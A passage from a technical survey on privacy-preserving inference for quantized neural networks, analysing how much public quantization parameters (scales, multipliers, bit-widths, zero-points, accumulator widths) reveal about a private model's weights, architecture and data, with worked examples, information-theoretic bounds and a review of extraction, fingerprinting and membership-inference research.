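The multiplier is then the weight scale itself. With symmetric weights, a multiplier of 0.004 again gives a largest weight of 0.508.

This could expose every weight scale in a network. MobileNet v1, an image classifier for phones, has 28 layers with weights, and ReLU6 follows all but the last in the usual quantized version. If all the activations between layers use the scale 6/255, the multipliers of the 26 middle layers equal their weight scales. The client also knows the scales of the network's input and output, so it can calculate the weight scales of the first and last layers. These results are correct only if the activations use the full range from 0 to 6. If calibration found a smaller range in some layer, the client's estimate would be wrong by the same proportion.

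Dalskov and colleagues tested networks that use ReLU6 heavily, but this leak does not affect their protocol because they regard parameters fitted to each layer as information about the model and hide them from the servers.

**Per-channel scales.** With per-channel scales, the multiplier of channel c is M_c = s_c · a_in/a_out. All channels in a layer share the same two activation scales, so these cancel when the attacker divides one multiplier by another:

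M_1/M_2 = s_1/s_2 = max|W_1|/max|W_2|.

If the multipliers of two channels are 0.004 and 0.001, the largest weight in the first channel is four times that in the second. A layer with 256 channels reveals 255 such ratios, leaving only the overall size unknown. With max calibration, the ratios are exact apart from rounding in the stored multipliers.

Per-channel scales are standard for 8-bit weights, so a protocol that publishes an ordinary quantized model's multipliers would usually reveal these ratios. With batch normalization, the ratios describe the folded weights, so they combine the size of a channel's original weights with the size of its rescaling factor.

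**Additions and concatenations.** Where a network adds the input of a block of layers to its output, the parties also need the ratio of the two scales. If this ratio, R = a_0/a_2, is public for a block of two layers, then

s_1 · s_2 = M_1 · M_2/R.

The attacker now knows the product of the weight scales in each block, not just over the whole network. If M_1 = 0.004, M_2 = 0.002 and R = 0.5, the product of the two weight scales is 0.000016, so their geometric mean is 0.004. In ResNet-50, 12 of the 16 blocks add their input unchanged, so public multipliers and ratios would give the product of the three weight scales in each of those blocks.

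When a network joins the outputs of parallel layers into one array, Jacob and colleagues require all the joined arrays to have the same scale. If two of the parallel layers also read the same input, the ratio of their multipliers equals the ratio of their weight scales.

**Bias scales.** A quantized model file may also list a scale for each layer's biases. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes the usual format, in which this scale is the product of the layer's weight and input scales, s_i · a_(i−1). The parties in a secure inference protocol don't need this scale, because they just add the shared integers.

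Publishing the bias scales would remove all ambiguity about the weight and activation scales. In network A, the bias scale of the first layer is 0.01 · 0.02 = 0.0002. Dividing it by the known input scale of 0.02 gives the weight scale, 0.01, and dividing it by the multiplier of 0.004 gives the next activation scale, 0.05. The attacker can then repeat the calculation for each remaining layer. An owner who publishes multipliers should therefore check that the bias scales are not in the same file.

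### Power-of-two scales

Rounding scales to powers of two hides most of their digits. Suppose the owner chooses the smallest power of two that covers the largest weight, and the public scale is 2^−f with f = 7. The integers then cover weights up to 127 · 2^−7 = 0.992. If the largest weight were 0.496 or less, the owner would have chosen 2^−8 or smaller, so the attacker knows that the largest weight is between 0.496 and 0.992.

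An attacker can still use the public number to estimate the size of the largest weight to within a factor of two. If calibration gives scales of 0.004 and 0.0075 for two layers, both round up to 2^−7, and the attacker cannot tell them apart. If it gives 0.004 and 0.04, the attacker sees 2^−7 and 2^−4 and knows that the second layer has much larger weights.

If only the multiplier is public, this uncertainty adds to the ambiguity described above. A multiplier of 2^−8 reveals only that the exponents of the three scales combine to 8. In the ReLU6 case, an owner who uses powers of two throughout must replace 6/255 with 2^−5, the smallest power of two that covers the range. If all activations use this scale, the multiplier again equals the weight scale, but that scale is now restricted to powers of two.

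### Counting the leak in bits

A public value of K bits reveals at most K bits about the weights on average, whatever the attacker does with it. It has only 2^K possible values, so the attacker can learn at most which of 2^K groups the model belongs to.

A multiplier in the format of Jacob and colleagues takes about 36 bits to specify. The integer part lies between 2^30 and 2^31, which leaves 30 free bits, and the number of bits to drop takes about 6 more. MobileNet v1 has 28 such multipliers if each layer has one, so together they reveal at most about 1,000 bits about the weights. The network has about 4.2 million weights, which take up 34 million bits at 8 bits each.

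Public scales amount to far more data when a large language model uses per-group scales. A model with 7 billion weights in groups of 128 has about 55 million scales. At 16 bits each, they total 875 million bits, or 0.125 bits per weight, which is about 3% of the size of the 4-bit weights.

These totals are the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each, so they are upper limits, not measured leaks. The second row assumes each layer's exponent has 16 possible values.

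| Model and public parameters | Number of parameters | Limit in bits | Limit per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1, one multiplier per layer | 28 | about 1,000 | 0.00024 |
| MobileNet v1, one power of two per layer | 28 | 112 | 0.00003 |
| ResNet-50, one multiplier per channel | 27,560 | about 1 million | 0.04 |
| 7-billion-weight language model, one scale per 128 weights | about 55 million | 875 million | 0.125 |

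The limit per weight is more than 500 times higher in the last row than in the first. If "massive" refers to the amount of information, the claim that public scales leak "massive" amounts of data is therefore hard to support for a model with one scale per layer. The claim is more plausible for per-group scales, but the protocols discussed so far do not publish them.

The limit holds even though one scale reveals something about every weight it covers. Suppose an attacker thinks a group of 128 weights is equally likely to range from −0.5 to 0.5 or from −1 to 1. The scale shows which range is correct, which improves the attacker's guess for all 128 weights. But the attacker gains only one bit in total, not 128, because the scale only distinguishes between two equally likely ranges. Finding the individual weights within the range is as hard as before.

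A bit count also doesn't measure how useful the bits are. In a 36-bit multiplier, the first few bits give the approximate size and the rest add precision. Rounding the multiplier to a power of two removes most of the bits but keeps the approximate size, which may be all an attacker wants.

### Mutual information

A public value can leak at most as many bits as it contains, and it leaks fewer if the attacker could already predict part of it. Mutual information measures the actual leak by comparing what the attacker knows before and after seeing the value. *Private Inference in Quantized Models* (Deng, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2023) uses it to measure how much a server reveals about its weights.

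The definition uses entropy, H, which is the average number of bits needed to describe an unknown value. It is high when many values are equally likely and zero when the value is certain. If W stands for the weights and Q for the public value, the mutual information is

I(W;Q) = H(W) − H(W|Q),

the uncertainty about the weights before seeing Q minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. One can also calculate it as H(Q) − H(Q|W). If the weights completely determine Q, as they do with a max-calibrated weight scale, the last term is zero and the leak equals H(Q).

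For example, suppose an attacker who has seen many similar models expects a layer's exponent f to be 7 with probability one half, and 6 or 8 with probability one quarter each. The entropy is ½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ¼ · 2 = 1.5 bits. If the same were true of all 28 layers in MobileNet v1, the exponents would reveal at most 42 bits, compared with the limit of 112 in the table. Applying this to real models would require estimating how scales vary between trained networks.

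Deng and colleagues study a different kind of protocol, in which the server deliberately publishes part of its weights. The server has n weights, each +1 or −1, and the user has n real numbers x_1 to x_n. The goal is for the server to obtain their dot product. The server divides its weights into t segments and flips all the signs in any segment that begins with −1. Every segment now begins with +1, so the server publishes only the remaining signs in each segment.

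Suppose the six weights are +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +1 and there are two segments of three. The second segment begins with −1, so the server flips it to +1, +1, −1. It publishes −1, −1 for the first segment and +1, −1 for the second. The user adds the missing +1 to each and sends back two sums:

x_1 − x_2 − x_3 and x_4 + x_5 − x_6.

The server flipped the second segment, so it subtracts the second sum from the first to get the correct dot product. The user has learned four of the six bits in the weights. The other two, which record whether the server flipped each segment, remain secret. In general, the protocol reveals n − t bits about the weights to the user and t sums of the user's data to the server.

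Deng and colleagues prove that, if the weights are ±1 and the server combines the sums with a polynomial, the number of bits the server reveals plus the number of sums the user reveals must be at least n. The server can therefore protect its weights better only by learning more about the user's data. This trade-off does not apply to public scales, because secure inference based on secret sharing or encryption hides both the weights and the sums. Counting the bits revealed still allows a comparison. The example above reveals about 0.67 bits per weight, more than five times the limit for a language model with public per-group scales.

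The same researchers also prove that the average number of published bits is at least the mutual information. This restates, from the server's side, the rule that K public bits reveal at most K bits.

A server can reveal less than it publishes by adding randomness. In the protocol from *Approximate Private Inference in Quantized Models* (Deng and Raviv, 2023), the server randomly changes a few weights before it publishes anything. Suppose the server in the example flips either one of its six weights or none, with all seven options equally likely. It still publishes four bits, but the user no longer knows which option produced them. H(Q|W) is now log2(7), about 2.8 bits, so the leak falls from 4 bits to about 1.2. Because the weights may have changed, the server gets only an approximate dot product.

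## What public bit-widths and zero-points say about the structure

Most secure inference protocols reveal a network's structure regardless of how the network is quantized, so a public bit-width or zero-point is a leak only if it reveals something beyond that structure.

### What the parties know anyway

*GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) distinguishes a network's architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and their activation functions) from its parameters (the trained numbers inside the layers). Most protocols protect only the parameters. *OptiPrime* (2026), a client-server system, makes the architecture and all array dimensions public. In *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023), both parties also know the mean and standard deviation of the private training set.

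Layer sizes are hard to hide because they determine how many messages the parties exchange. In the protocol of Zeng and colleagues, for example, a 64 by 576 matrix of 4-bit weights takes 147,456 oblivious transfers, which the client can count.

GAZELLE hides more of a model's structure than most secure inference protocols. The client encrypts its data, the server computes each linear layer without the client's help, and the client gets back an encrypted result. The client learns how many layers there are and how many values each one produces, but not the size of a convolution's filters, the stride (how far the filter moves at each step), or whether a layer is convolutional or fully connected.

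### Bit-widths and layer sensitivity

If every layer has 8-bit weights, the bit-widths reveal nothing about how the layers differ. Mixed-precision quantization gives more bits to layers where rounding does more damage, so its bit-widths partly rank the layers by sensitivity.

Zeng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both base their bit-widths on HAWQ, a series of methods that measure sensitivity with the Hessian. According to the survey *Mixed-Precision Neural Networks* (2022), the first version ranked layers by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the training loss's greatest curvature in any direction, and a person then chose the bit-widths. *HAWQ-V2* (2019) uses the average of all the eigenvalues and automates the choice. It considers only assignments that never give a more sensitive layer fewer bits, and picks the one with the least estimated damage for a given model size. A network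 with 50 layers and four possible bit-widths has about 10^30 assignments, but only about 23,000 of them meet this condition for a given ranking.

Under this rule, a layer with more bits is always at least as sensitive as a layer with fewer. The attacker gets a correct but coarse ranking, because layers with the same bit-width are tied. If 25 of 50 layers have 4 bits and the rest have 2, the bit-widths reveal which half is more sensitive. This is about 47 bits of information, while a complete ranking of 50 layers would be about 214 bits.

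Later methods also consider speed or communication, which makes the ranking less reliable. *HAWQV3* (2020) points out that going from 8 to 4 bits does not necessarily halve the time a layer takes, so a layer that gains little speed should keep its 8 bits even if it is insensitive to rounding. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to communication. Like Zeng and colleagues, they estimate the damage at each bit-width as the layer's average Hessian trace times its squared rounding error. The owner also calculates how much communication each layer needs at each bit-width, and a solver picks the combination with the least total damage within the communication limit.

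Suppose a network has three layers, each with 2-bit or 4-bit weights, and the limit is 60 megabytes:

| Layer | Damage at 2 bits | Damage at 4 bits | Megabytes at 2 bits | Megabytes at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 30 | 60 |

With 2 bits everywhere, the network needs 50 megabytes, which leaves room for 4 bits in layer A or layer B but not in layer C. The owner chooses layer A because the extra bits reduce the damage by 8 there and by only 4 in layer B. In layer C they would have reduced it by 10. An attacker who read the bit-widths as a ranking of sensitivity would wrongly conclude that layer C is less sensitive than layer A.

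Real layers also differ in how much communication a given bit-width requires. Xu and colleagues compared several combinations of bit-widths on ResNet-50. The combination that needed the least communication was 4-bit weights with 2-bit activations in the first stage, and 2-bit weights with 4-bit activations in the last. Wide weights in an early layer may therefore mean that the extra bits added little communication there.

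An attacker can partly correct for this, because communication depends only on the layer dimensions and bit-widths, which are public. In the example, the attacker can calculate both megabyte columns. Giving the extra bits to layer B instead of layer A would have required the same amount of communication, so layer A must benefit at least as much as layer B. Giving them to layer C would have required more communication, so the attacker learns nothing about layer C. In general, any assignment that needs no more communication than the published one must do at least as much estimated damage. If the owner had limited running time instead of communication, the attacker would also need to know how fast the owner's hardware runs each layer.

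These comparisons concern the estimated damage from quantization, which depends on rounding error as well as the Hessian trace. A layer can get extra bits because the loss is sensitive to its weights, or because its weights have a wide range and therefore larger rounding errors. Public scales help separate the two explanations, since the total squared rounding error of a layer with n weights and scale s is roughly n·s²/12.

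Activation bit-widths may reveal nothing beyond what the weight bit-widths already reveal. *End-to-end codesign of Hessian-aware quantized neural networks for FPGAs and ASICs* (2023) describes a search over weight bit-widths from 4 to 8 in which activations always get three bits more than the weights, so anyone who knows this rule can calculate one from the other.

The outlier setting of Zeng and colleagues, which lets the top bit of a weight count for more, may also reveal little. They apply it to layers whose largest weight is many standard deviations above the average, but they found such outliers consistently across layers because their convolution method's weight transformation creates them. If nearly every layer uses the setting, it hardly distinguishes one model from another.

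No experiment appears to have measured how much bit-widths reveal about a private model. Such an experiment would have to account for what the attacker could already predict. An attacker who knows that the model is a ResNet-50 can run the same bit-width search on a public ResNet-50. If the private model's bit-widths are close to the ones this search finds, publishing them reveals almost nothing.

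### Accumulator widths and layer size

An accumulator holds the running sum of a dot product. The product of two 8-bit integers fits in 16 bits, and Dalskov and colleagues note that a sum of N such products fits in 16 + log2 N bits. If the owner uses exactly this many bits, rounded up to a whole number, anyone who sees the width can infer a range for N. For example, a 26-bit accumulator leaves 10 bits for log2 N, so N is between 513 and 1,024.

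For a convolution, N is the number of positions in the filter times the number of input channels, and for a fully connected layer, it is the total number of inputs. In the systems of Xu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues, the client already knows N from the layer's dimensions. The bit-width would matter in a system like GAZELLE, which hides the filter size.

Suppose a client of such a system sees that a layer has 200,704 inputs. This is 56 · 56 · 64, the size of an array in the first stage of ResNet-50, so the client guesses that the input has 64 channels. The accumulator width would then identify the type of layer and the filter size:

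| Layer | Products per sum, N | Smallest guaranteed width |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 1 by 1 filter | 64 | 22 bits |
| Convolution, 3 by 3 filter | 576 | 26 bits |
| Convolution, 5 by 5 filter | 1,600 | 27 bits |
| Convolution, 7 by 7 filter | 3,136 | 28 bits |
| Fully connected | 200,704 | 34 bits |

GAZELLE does not have this leak. Juvekar and colleagues use one 20-bit modulus for the inputs and sums of all layers, so the client cannot read a separate width for each layer. Fitting accumulator widths tightly to each layer to save bandwidth would reveal part of what GAZELLE hides.

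An accumulator width fitted to the actual weights would reveal more than the layer's size. Zeng and colleagues use a tighter bound for the fixed transformations in their convolution method. They add up the absolute values in each column of the transformation matrix and take the logarithm of the largest total to get the number of extra bits needed. This reveals nothing private because the matrices are public constants. If an owner applied the same bound to private weights, the width would reveal the sum of their absolute values to within a factor of two.

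Suppose the inputs have 8 bits and the largest such sum in any output channel is 10,000. The bound gives 8 + 14 = 22 bits. An attacker who sees this width knows that the largest sum is between 8,193 and 16,384. If each channel has 576 weights, the integer weights in the channel with the largest sum have an average absolute value between about 14 and 28. None of the secure inference systems discussed here chooses its accumulator widths this way.

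### Zero-points and activation functions

The zero-point of a layer's output can indicate which activation function the layer uses. A zero-point of 0 for integers from 0 to 255, or −128 for integers from −128 to 127, means that the calibrated range has no negative values. The layer probably uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, but a sigmoid, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, gives the same zero-point.

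The scale can help to tell activation functions apart. A sigmoid has a scale of at most 1/255, about 0.004, while ReLU's output has no upper limit, so its scale can be almost any size. A zero-point of 0 with a scale of 6/255 suggests ReLU6. A single layer with these values could be an ordinary ReLU whose largest output happens to be 6, but the same scale in 20 layers would be hard to explain without ReLU6.

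Some functions used in transformers go slightly below zero before they level off. GELU's lowest value is about −0.17 and SiLU's is about −0.28. If the calibrated range runs from the lowest value up to 6, GELU has a scale of 0.0242 and a zero-point of 7, while SiLU has a scale of 0.0246 and a zero-point of 11. Multiplying each scale by its zero-point and negating the result gives lower limits of about −0.17 and −0.27, which are far enough apart to identify the function.

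The parties usually know the activation function already, because each function needs its own protocol. Xu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues also use the positions of the ReLU layers to save communication. After a ReLU, both parties know the shared numbers are not negative, so they can more easily check whether the shares wrapped around. By Xu and colleagues' formulas, extending an 8-bit number to 16 bits takes roughly 1,150 bits of communication, or roughly 260 if the sign is known.

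A zero-point would reveal more if the parties evaluated activation functions with private lookup tables, since an observer can't tell tables of the same size apart. Symmetric quantization removes this signal because every zero-point is 0, whatever the function. Dalskov and colleagues allow other zero-points but secret-share them.

### Protocols that hide the architecture

Some systems hide more of the architecture than GAZELLE does. Public bit-widths could undo this protection, depending on how the system works.

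*C2PI* (2023) hides the later layers of a network by running them outside the cryptographic protocol. The server receives an intermediate result in the clear and computes the rest alone, so the client does not need the bit-widths of these layers and learns nothing about them from quantization. In exchange, the client gives up some protection for its input. The evidence for the input's privacy is that attacks often failed to reconstruct it from an intermediate result, which is weaker than a cryptographic proof.

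Another approach is to add dummy parts. *PolyDNN* (2021) replaces a network with a polynomial that approximates it and adds dummy nodes at random positions. The dummy nodes' outgoing weights are zero, so they do not affect the result. *PolyDNN* acknowledges that the degree of the polynomial "might be a telling factor". If a cubic polynomial approximates each activation function, the degree triples with every layer, so a degree of 81 suggests four layers.

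Accumulator widths could expose dummy nodes in a quantized network. Suppose a model's owner uses 8-bit numbers and pads a layer from 500 inputs to 1,000. The smallest accumulator width guaranteed to avoid overflow rises from 25 to 26 bits. If the owner leaves the width at 25 bits, an attacker can tell that at most 512 of the inputs are real.

Mixed precision could expose whole dummy layers. Juvekar and colleagues say that GAZELLE could hide the number of layers by adding extra ones, though this would require more computation. An extra layer that passes its input on unchanged needs only the weights 0 and 1, which fit in 2 bits without rounding error. Xu and colleagues' rule would estimate zero damage from quantizing it at any bit-width, so there would be no reason to give the layer more than the minimum. An attacker could then look for dummies among the layers with the fewest bits.

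The most complete attempts to hide a network's architecture use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden network produced a given output. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that many zero-knowledge systems still reveal the architecture. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hides the number and order of layers, the filter sizes, the strides and the residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. When proving 64 results at once for VGG16, an image classifier, the system took only 30% longer than the fastest earlier one. *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) aims to do the same with short proofs.

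A system of this kind would also have to hide bit-widths, or use the same one everywhere, because model owners have good reason to give residual connections more bits. Xu and colleagues tested a ResNet-32 with 4-bit weights and 3-bit activations. Increasing the residual connections from 3 to 8 bits raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.1% and increased communication by only 7%. If the bit-width of every array were public, anyone could locate the residual connections by looking for the 8-bit arrays. Nobody appears to have tried to reconstruct a hidden architecture from bit-widths in an experiment.

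## What an attacker could do with the leaked parameters

An attacker might try to use public quantization parameters to identify the public model the owner started from, copy the private model's weights, or learn about the data used to build it. Nobody appears to have done any of this against a secure inference system, so the evidence comes from attacks in other settings.

How much the parameters add to an attacker's knowledge depends on who the attacker is. A client can also learn a lot from the model's outputs, which secure inference does not hide from it. In outsourced inference, the servers see only random-looking shares of the outputs, so the public parameters may be all they learn about the model beyond its structure.

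### Recognizing the base model

Many companies build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it further on their own data. An attacker who recognizes the public model already has a close approximation of the private weights. Some owners use low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small number of weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker then has to extract only those weights.

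Recognizing a model takes very little information. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares a model with 37 public base models. Picking one of 37 takes about 5 bits, and telling apart all 2.9 million repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face would take about 22. The limit of about 1,000 bits for MobileNet's 28 multipliers therefore does not protect against this kind of attack.

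The closest evidence comes from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which identifies a language model's origin from one statistic per weight matrix. It calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each of a layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), giving four curves that show how the standard deviation changes with depth. It then normalizes each curve to mean 0 and variance 1 and correlates the curves of two models.

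Among twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The correlation between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, so Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had derived its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied this. The method also worked on a model whose origin was not in dispute. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had virtually the same curves as Meta's original.

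Bin Adil and Aamir combine these curves with three other signals: normalization parameters and biases, samples of individual weights, and the singular values of weight matrices. They tested their tool on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time and reported no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. However, an attacker who sees only scales has no weight samples and cannot calculate singular values, so these results do not show how well the tool would work with scales alone. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) is also based on singular values.

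A max-calibrated scale also gives the largest weight, not the standard deviation, and neither Yoon and colleagues nor Bin Adil and Aamir test maxima. If the weights followed a normal distribution, the largest weight would carry nearly the same information as the standard deviation. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it would typically be about 5.5 standard deviations from zero, and that multiple would vary by only about 4% between random matrices.

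Outliers break this link, because a single very large weight sets the maximum but hardly changes the standard deviation. The maxima might still identify the model, since light fine-tuning barely changes individual weights. In Bin Adil and Aamir's samples, the weights of Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned Llama 2, had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with those of the original. This corresponds to a change of about 2% of the typical weight, which would usually change the largest weight by less than 1%.

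If only the multipliers are public, the comparison is harder because multipliers depend on activation scales, so the attacker has to calibrate each candidate model on data similar to the owner's. But the multipliers stay the same if the owner tries to disguise the model by shrinking one layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's to compensate. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) notes that transformers allow this too, since a change to an attention layer's value matrix can be undone in its output matrix. Such changes alter both the standard deviations and the maxima, but not the multipliers, because the activation scale between the two layers changes by the same factor. Networks A and B in the earlier example, which had identical multipliers, could be one network before and after this disguise.

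Per-channel multipliers would be a much better fingerprint. Their ratios within a layer do not depend on the calibration data, and a matrix with 4,096 output channels gives 4,095 ratios. These should be nearly uncorrelated between unrelated models because the order of channels is arbitrary, whereas depth curves correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. An owner could reorder the channels to prevent a direct comparison, but the attacker could then sort the ratios and compare them.

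A test that uses scales or multipliers alone is still missing. It would be easy to run, since it needs only public models, their fine-tuned versions and a standard quantizer. The result might not matter much for a client, who could instead use PhyloLM, a method Bin Adil and Aamir cite that builds family trees of language models from outputs alone. The servers in the outsourced form cannot use that method.

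### Copying the weights

An attacker can copy a model's behavior without recovering its weights by training a substitute on its answers. In *Breaking TinyML* (2026), substitutes trained only on predicted labels agreed with an image classifier on a small device 82.7% to 83.8% of the time. Agreement was about the same whether the classifier used 8-bit integers or full precision. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) also warns against treating quantization as a defense, because quantization adds noise to a language model's answers but leaves most of its behavior intact. Public multipliers would help this attacker only slightly, since they add one constraint per layer to a substitute with thousands or millions of weights.

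Cryptanalytic extraction, by contrast, tries to calculate the weights themselves. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explains the principle for ReLU networks. When a ReLU neuron's weighted sum crosses zero, the slope of the network's output changes, and the size of the change depends on which direction the attacker moves the input. The attacker can compare these changes across several directions to find the ratios between the neuron's weights.

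The comparison lets the attacker recover each neuron's weights only up to an unknown factor, because doubling them and halving the weights applied to the neuron's output produces the same function. In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the next layer's weights compensate for this factor, so the finished copy still behaves like the original.

An attacker who knows the quantization scale could use it to turn approximate weights into exact ones. If the scale is 0.01, every weight is a multiple of 0.01, so the attacker can round an estimate of 0.4963 to 0.50. This recovers the exact weight as long as the estimate is off by less than half a step, here 0.005. Rounding gives the wrong weight if the estimate is also multiplied by an unknown factor. With a factor of 3, the same estimate would be 1.489, which rounds to 1.49 rather than 0.50.

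The public scale does not reveal this factor, which is different for every neuron. The attacker can often find it from the ratios instead. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.50, −0.30 and 0.07, stored as the integers 50, −30 and 7. The attacker knows only that the second weight is −0.6 times the first and the third is 0.14 times the first. Guessing the first integer determines the other two:

| Guess for the first integer | Second | Third |
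|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6 | 1.4 |
| 25 | −15 | 3.5 |
| 50 | −30 | 7 |
| 100 | −60 | 14 |

Only 50 and 100 give whole numbers throughout, and 100 works because it is double the correct answer, 50. In a neuron with hundreds of weights, the true integers almost never share a common factor, so the smallest guess that works is almost certainly correct. With per-channel max calibration, the attacker can skip the guessing, because the integer with the largest magnitude in each channel is always 127 or −127.

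The attacker needs the bit-width for this, but not the scale. With 8 bits, the integers go up to 127, so rounding works if the errors are below about 0.4% of the largest possible weight. With 4 bits, the integers go up to 7, and errors of up to about 7% are acceptable. Finding the factor requires smaller errors, because a wrong guess fits as well as the right one when every estimate is off by almost half a step. An attacker who has the integers could then use the public multipliers to reproduce the quantized network exactly, because the multipliers determine how the network rounds each layer's output.

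The difficult part is getting good enough estimates from a quantized network. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), such attacks have relied on high-precision models, typically with 64-bit arithmetic, and on small or simple networks. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume 64-bit arithmetic and raw outputs. They extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, where earlier attacks had barely got past the third layer.

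Newer attacks need less numerical precision. Zheng and colleagues extracted a transformer block with over a million parameters, even when it ran in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. At this size, the attack took roughly 200,000 to 500,000 queries. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.11% in one 16-bit format and 0.82% in the other. These output errors do not show whether the recovered weights would round correctly to an integer grid. The attackers could also choose any input vectors and see the block's output directly, while a client normally sees only the whole model's output.

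Integer networks are even harder to attack, because a small change to the input often changes none of the integers inside. The output stays flat except for occasional jumps, so the attacker has no slope to measure. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that rounding the outputs to multiples of 2^−31 was enough to defeat the original attack from 2020. An output scale of 0.05 is about 100 million times coarser than 2^−31. As their title suggests, though, owners should not rely on rounding alone.

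Secure inference can even make extraction easier. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exploit wraparound in the ring, which causes jumps in the output even if the activation function is smooth. They used these jumps to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth, unbounded activation functions, and needed much lower precision than earlier attacks did.

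An attacker might also use a public scale directly in extraction if values wrap around. A ReLU threshold stays at zero whatever the unknown factor in a neuron's weights is, so it can't reveal their absolute size. But a number wraps at a nonzero limit that depends on the ring size and the scale, and an attacker who knows both could in principle use that limit to work out the absolute size. This would be true even of a constant scale such as 2^−16, which reveals nothing about the weights by itself.

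To test whether public scales make a model easier to copy, someone would have to attack the same integer network with and without them and compare the number of queries. A client willing to deviate from the protocol may not need the scales. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes how a client can tamper with intermediate values in some semi-honest protocols and extract a model more effectively than from an ordinary, unencrypted service.

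### Learning about the data

A max-calibrated activation scale records the largest value that any calibration example produced in that layer. These examples can be private, since owners may take them from the training data. For example, *Bits for Privacy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calibrated its models with 1,024 training images.

An attacker who had the weights could use the scales to test whether a suspected example was in the calibration set. They would run it through the network and compare its largest value in each layer with the published range. An example that exceeded the range in any layer was not in the set, while one that exactly matched the upper end of a range very probably was. Normally only one example sets each maximum, so 28 activation scales could expose at most about 28 of the 1,024 images.

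Reconstructing an unknown example from the scales is much less plausible. The 28 scales contain about 1,000 bits, while a single uncompressed color image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits.

The attacker usually does not have the weights, which is the main obstacle to the test. An attacker who has recognized the base model might have approximate weights, but then the values would not match exactly. The test also fails if the owner averages the ranges of many batches, as Jacob and colleagues do, or cuts off extreme values, because no single example then determines the scale.

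Nobody appears to have identified calibration examples from fixed scales. The closest experiment is the batch attack by Foerster and colleagues, which recovered tokens and also identified the exact image that another user had submitted, given a public data set that contained it. But each scale in that experiment came from a batch of only two inputs, one of which the attacker had chosen. A calibrated scale is computed from many examples and never changes, so the attacker cannot probe it with different inputs.

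A separate question is whether a public bit-width tells an attacker how much the model's outputs reveal about its training data. Researchers measure this leakage with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training set. Zhang, Qu and colleagues used an attack that trains 64 other models, half with the example and half without, and checks which group the target model's output resembles. They report how many training examples the attack identified when it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of examples outside the training set.

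On CIFAR-100, a data set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack found 37.7% of the training examples of a full-precision network. With one of the three quantization methods tested, the share fell to 22.0% for 2-bit weights and 0.3% for weights with only three possible values. The three-valued network classified 62.4% of test images correctly, compared with 70.2% at full precision. Quantizing to 4 bits made little difference to accuracy or leakage.

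Zhang, Qu and colleagues quantized only the weights. Fu, Li and Wang (2026) also quantized the activations in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, and reached a similar conclusion about 4 and 8 bits. On CIFAR-100, their most accurate attack, which also had access to the network's internals, was right 89.0% of the time at full precision and 78.5% to 88.5% at 4 bits, depending on the quantization method. At 2 bits, most attacks did little better than guessing, but the networks often became useless too. One exception was a MobileNetV2, which lost most of its leakage at 4 bits.

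Knowing that a model uses 4 or 8 bits therefore tells an attacker little about how well membership inference will work. None of these attacks needed a public scale.

Besides revealing membership, a biometric recognition model's outputs can help an attacker generate an image of a particular person's palm or iris. Liu and Zhu (2026) tested such attacks in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, counting an attempt as successful only if both the attacked model and an independent one recognized the image as that person. Against a full-precision palmprint model, 54% of attempts succeeded. Against their 4-bit version, designed to resist such attacks, 26% succeeded, but its accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 99.0% for the full-precision model. Against a similarly protected iris model, an attack using only the predicted labels still succeeded 63% of the time.

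### Are a few numbers per layer negligible?

One view, which underlies Lu and colleagues' warning about public scales, is that a protocol should hide every value that depends on the model. Its main advantage is that the owner does not have to predict future attacks. The limits of current attacks are a poor guide to what later ones can do. In November 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* considered query-based extraction inapplicable to its large convolutional networks, partly because they used 16-bit arithmetic. In December, Zheng and colleagues published their attack on a 16-bit transformer block. Low precision was no longer a reliable obstacle to extraction, although their target was a different kind of network.

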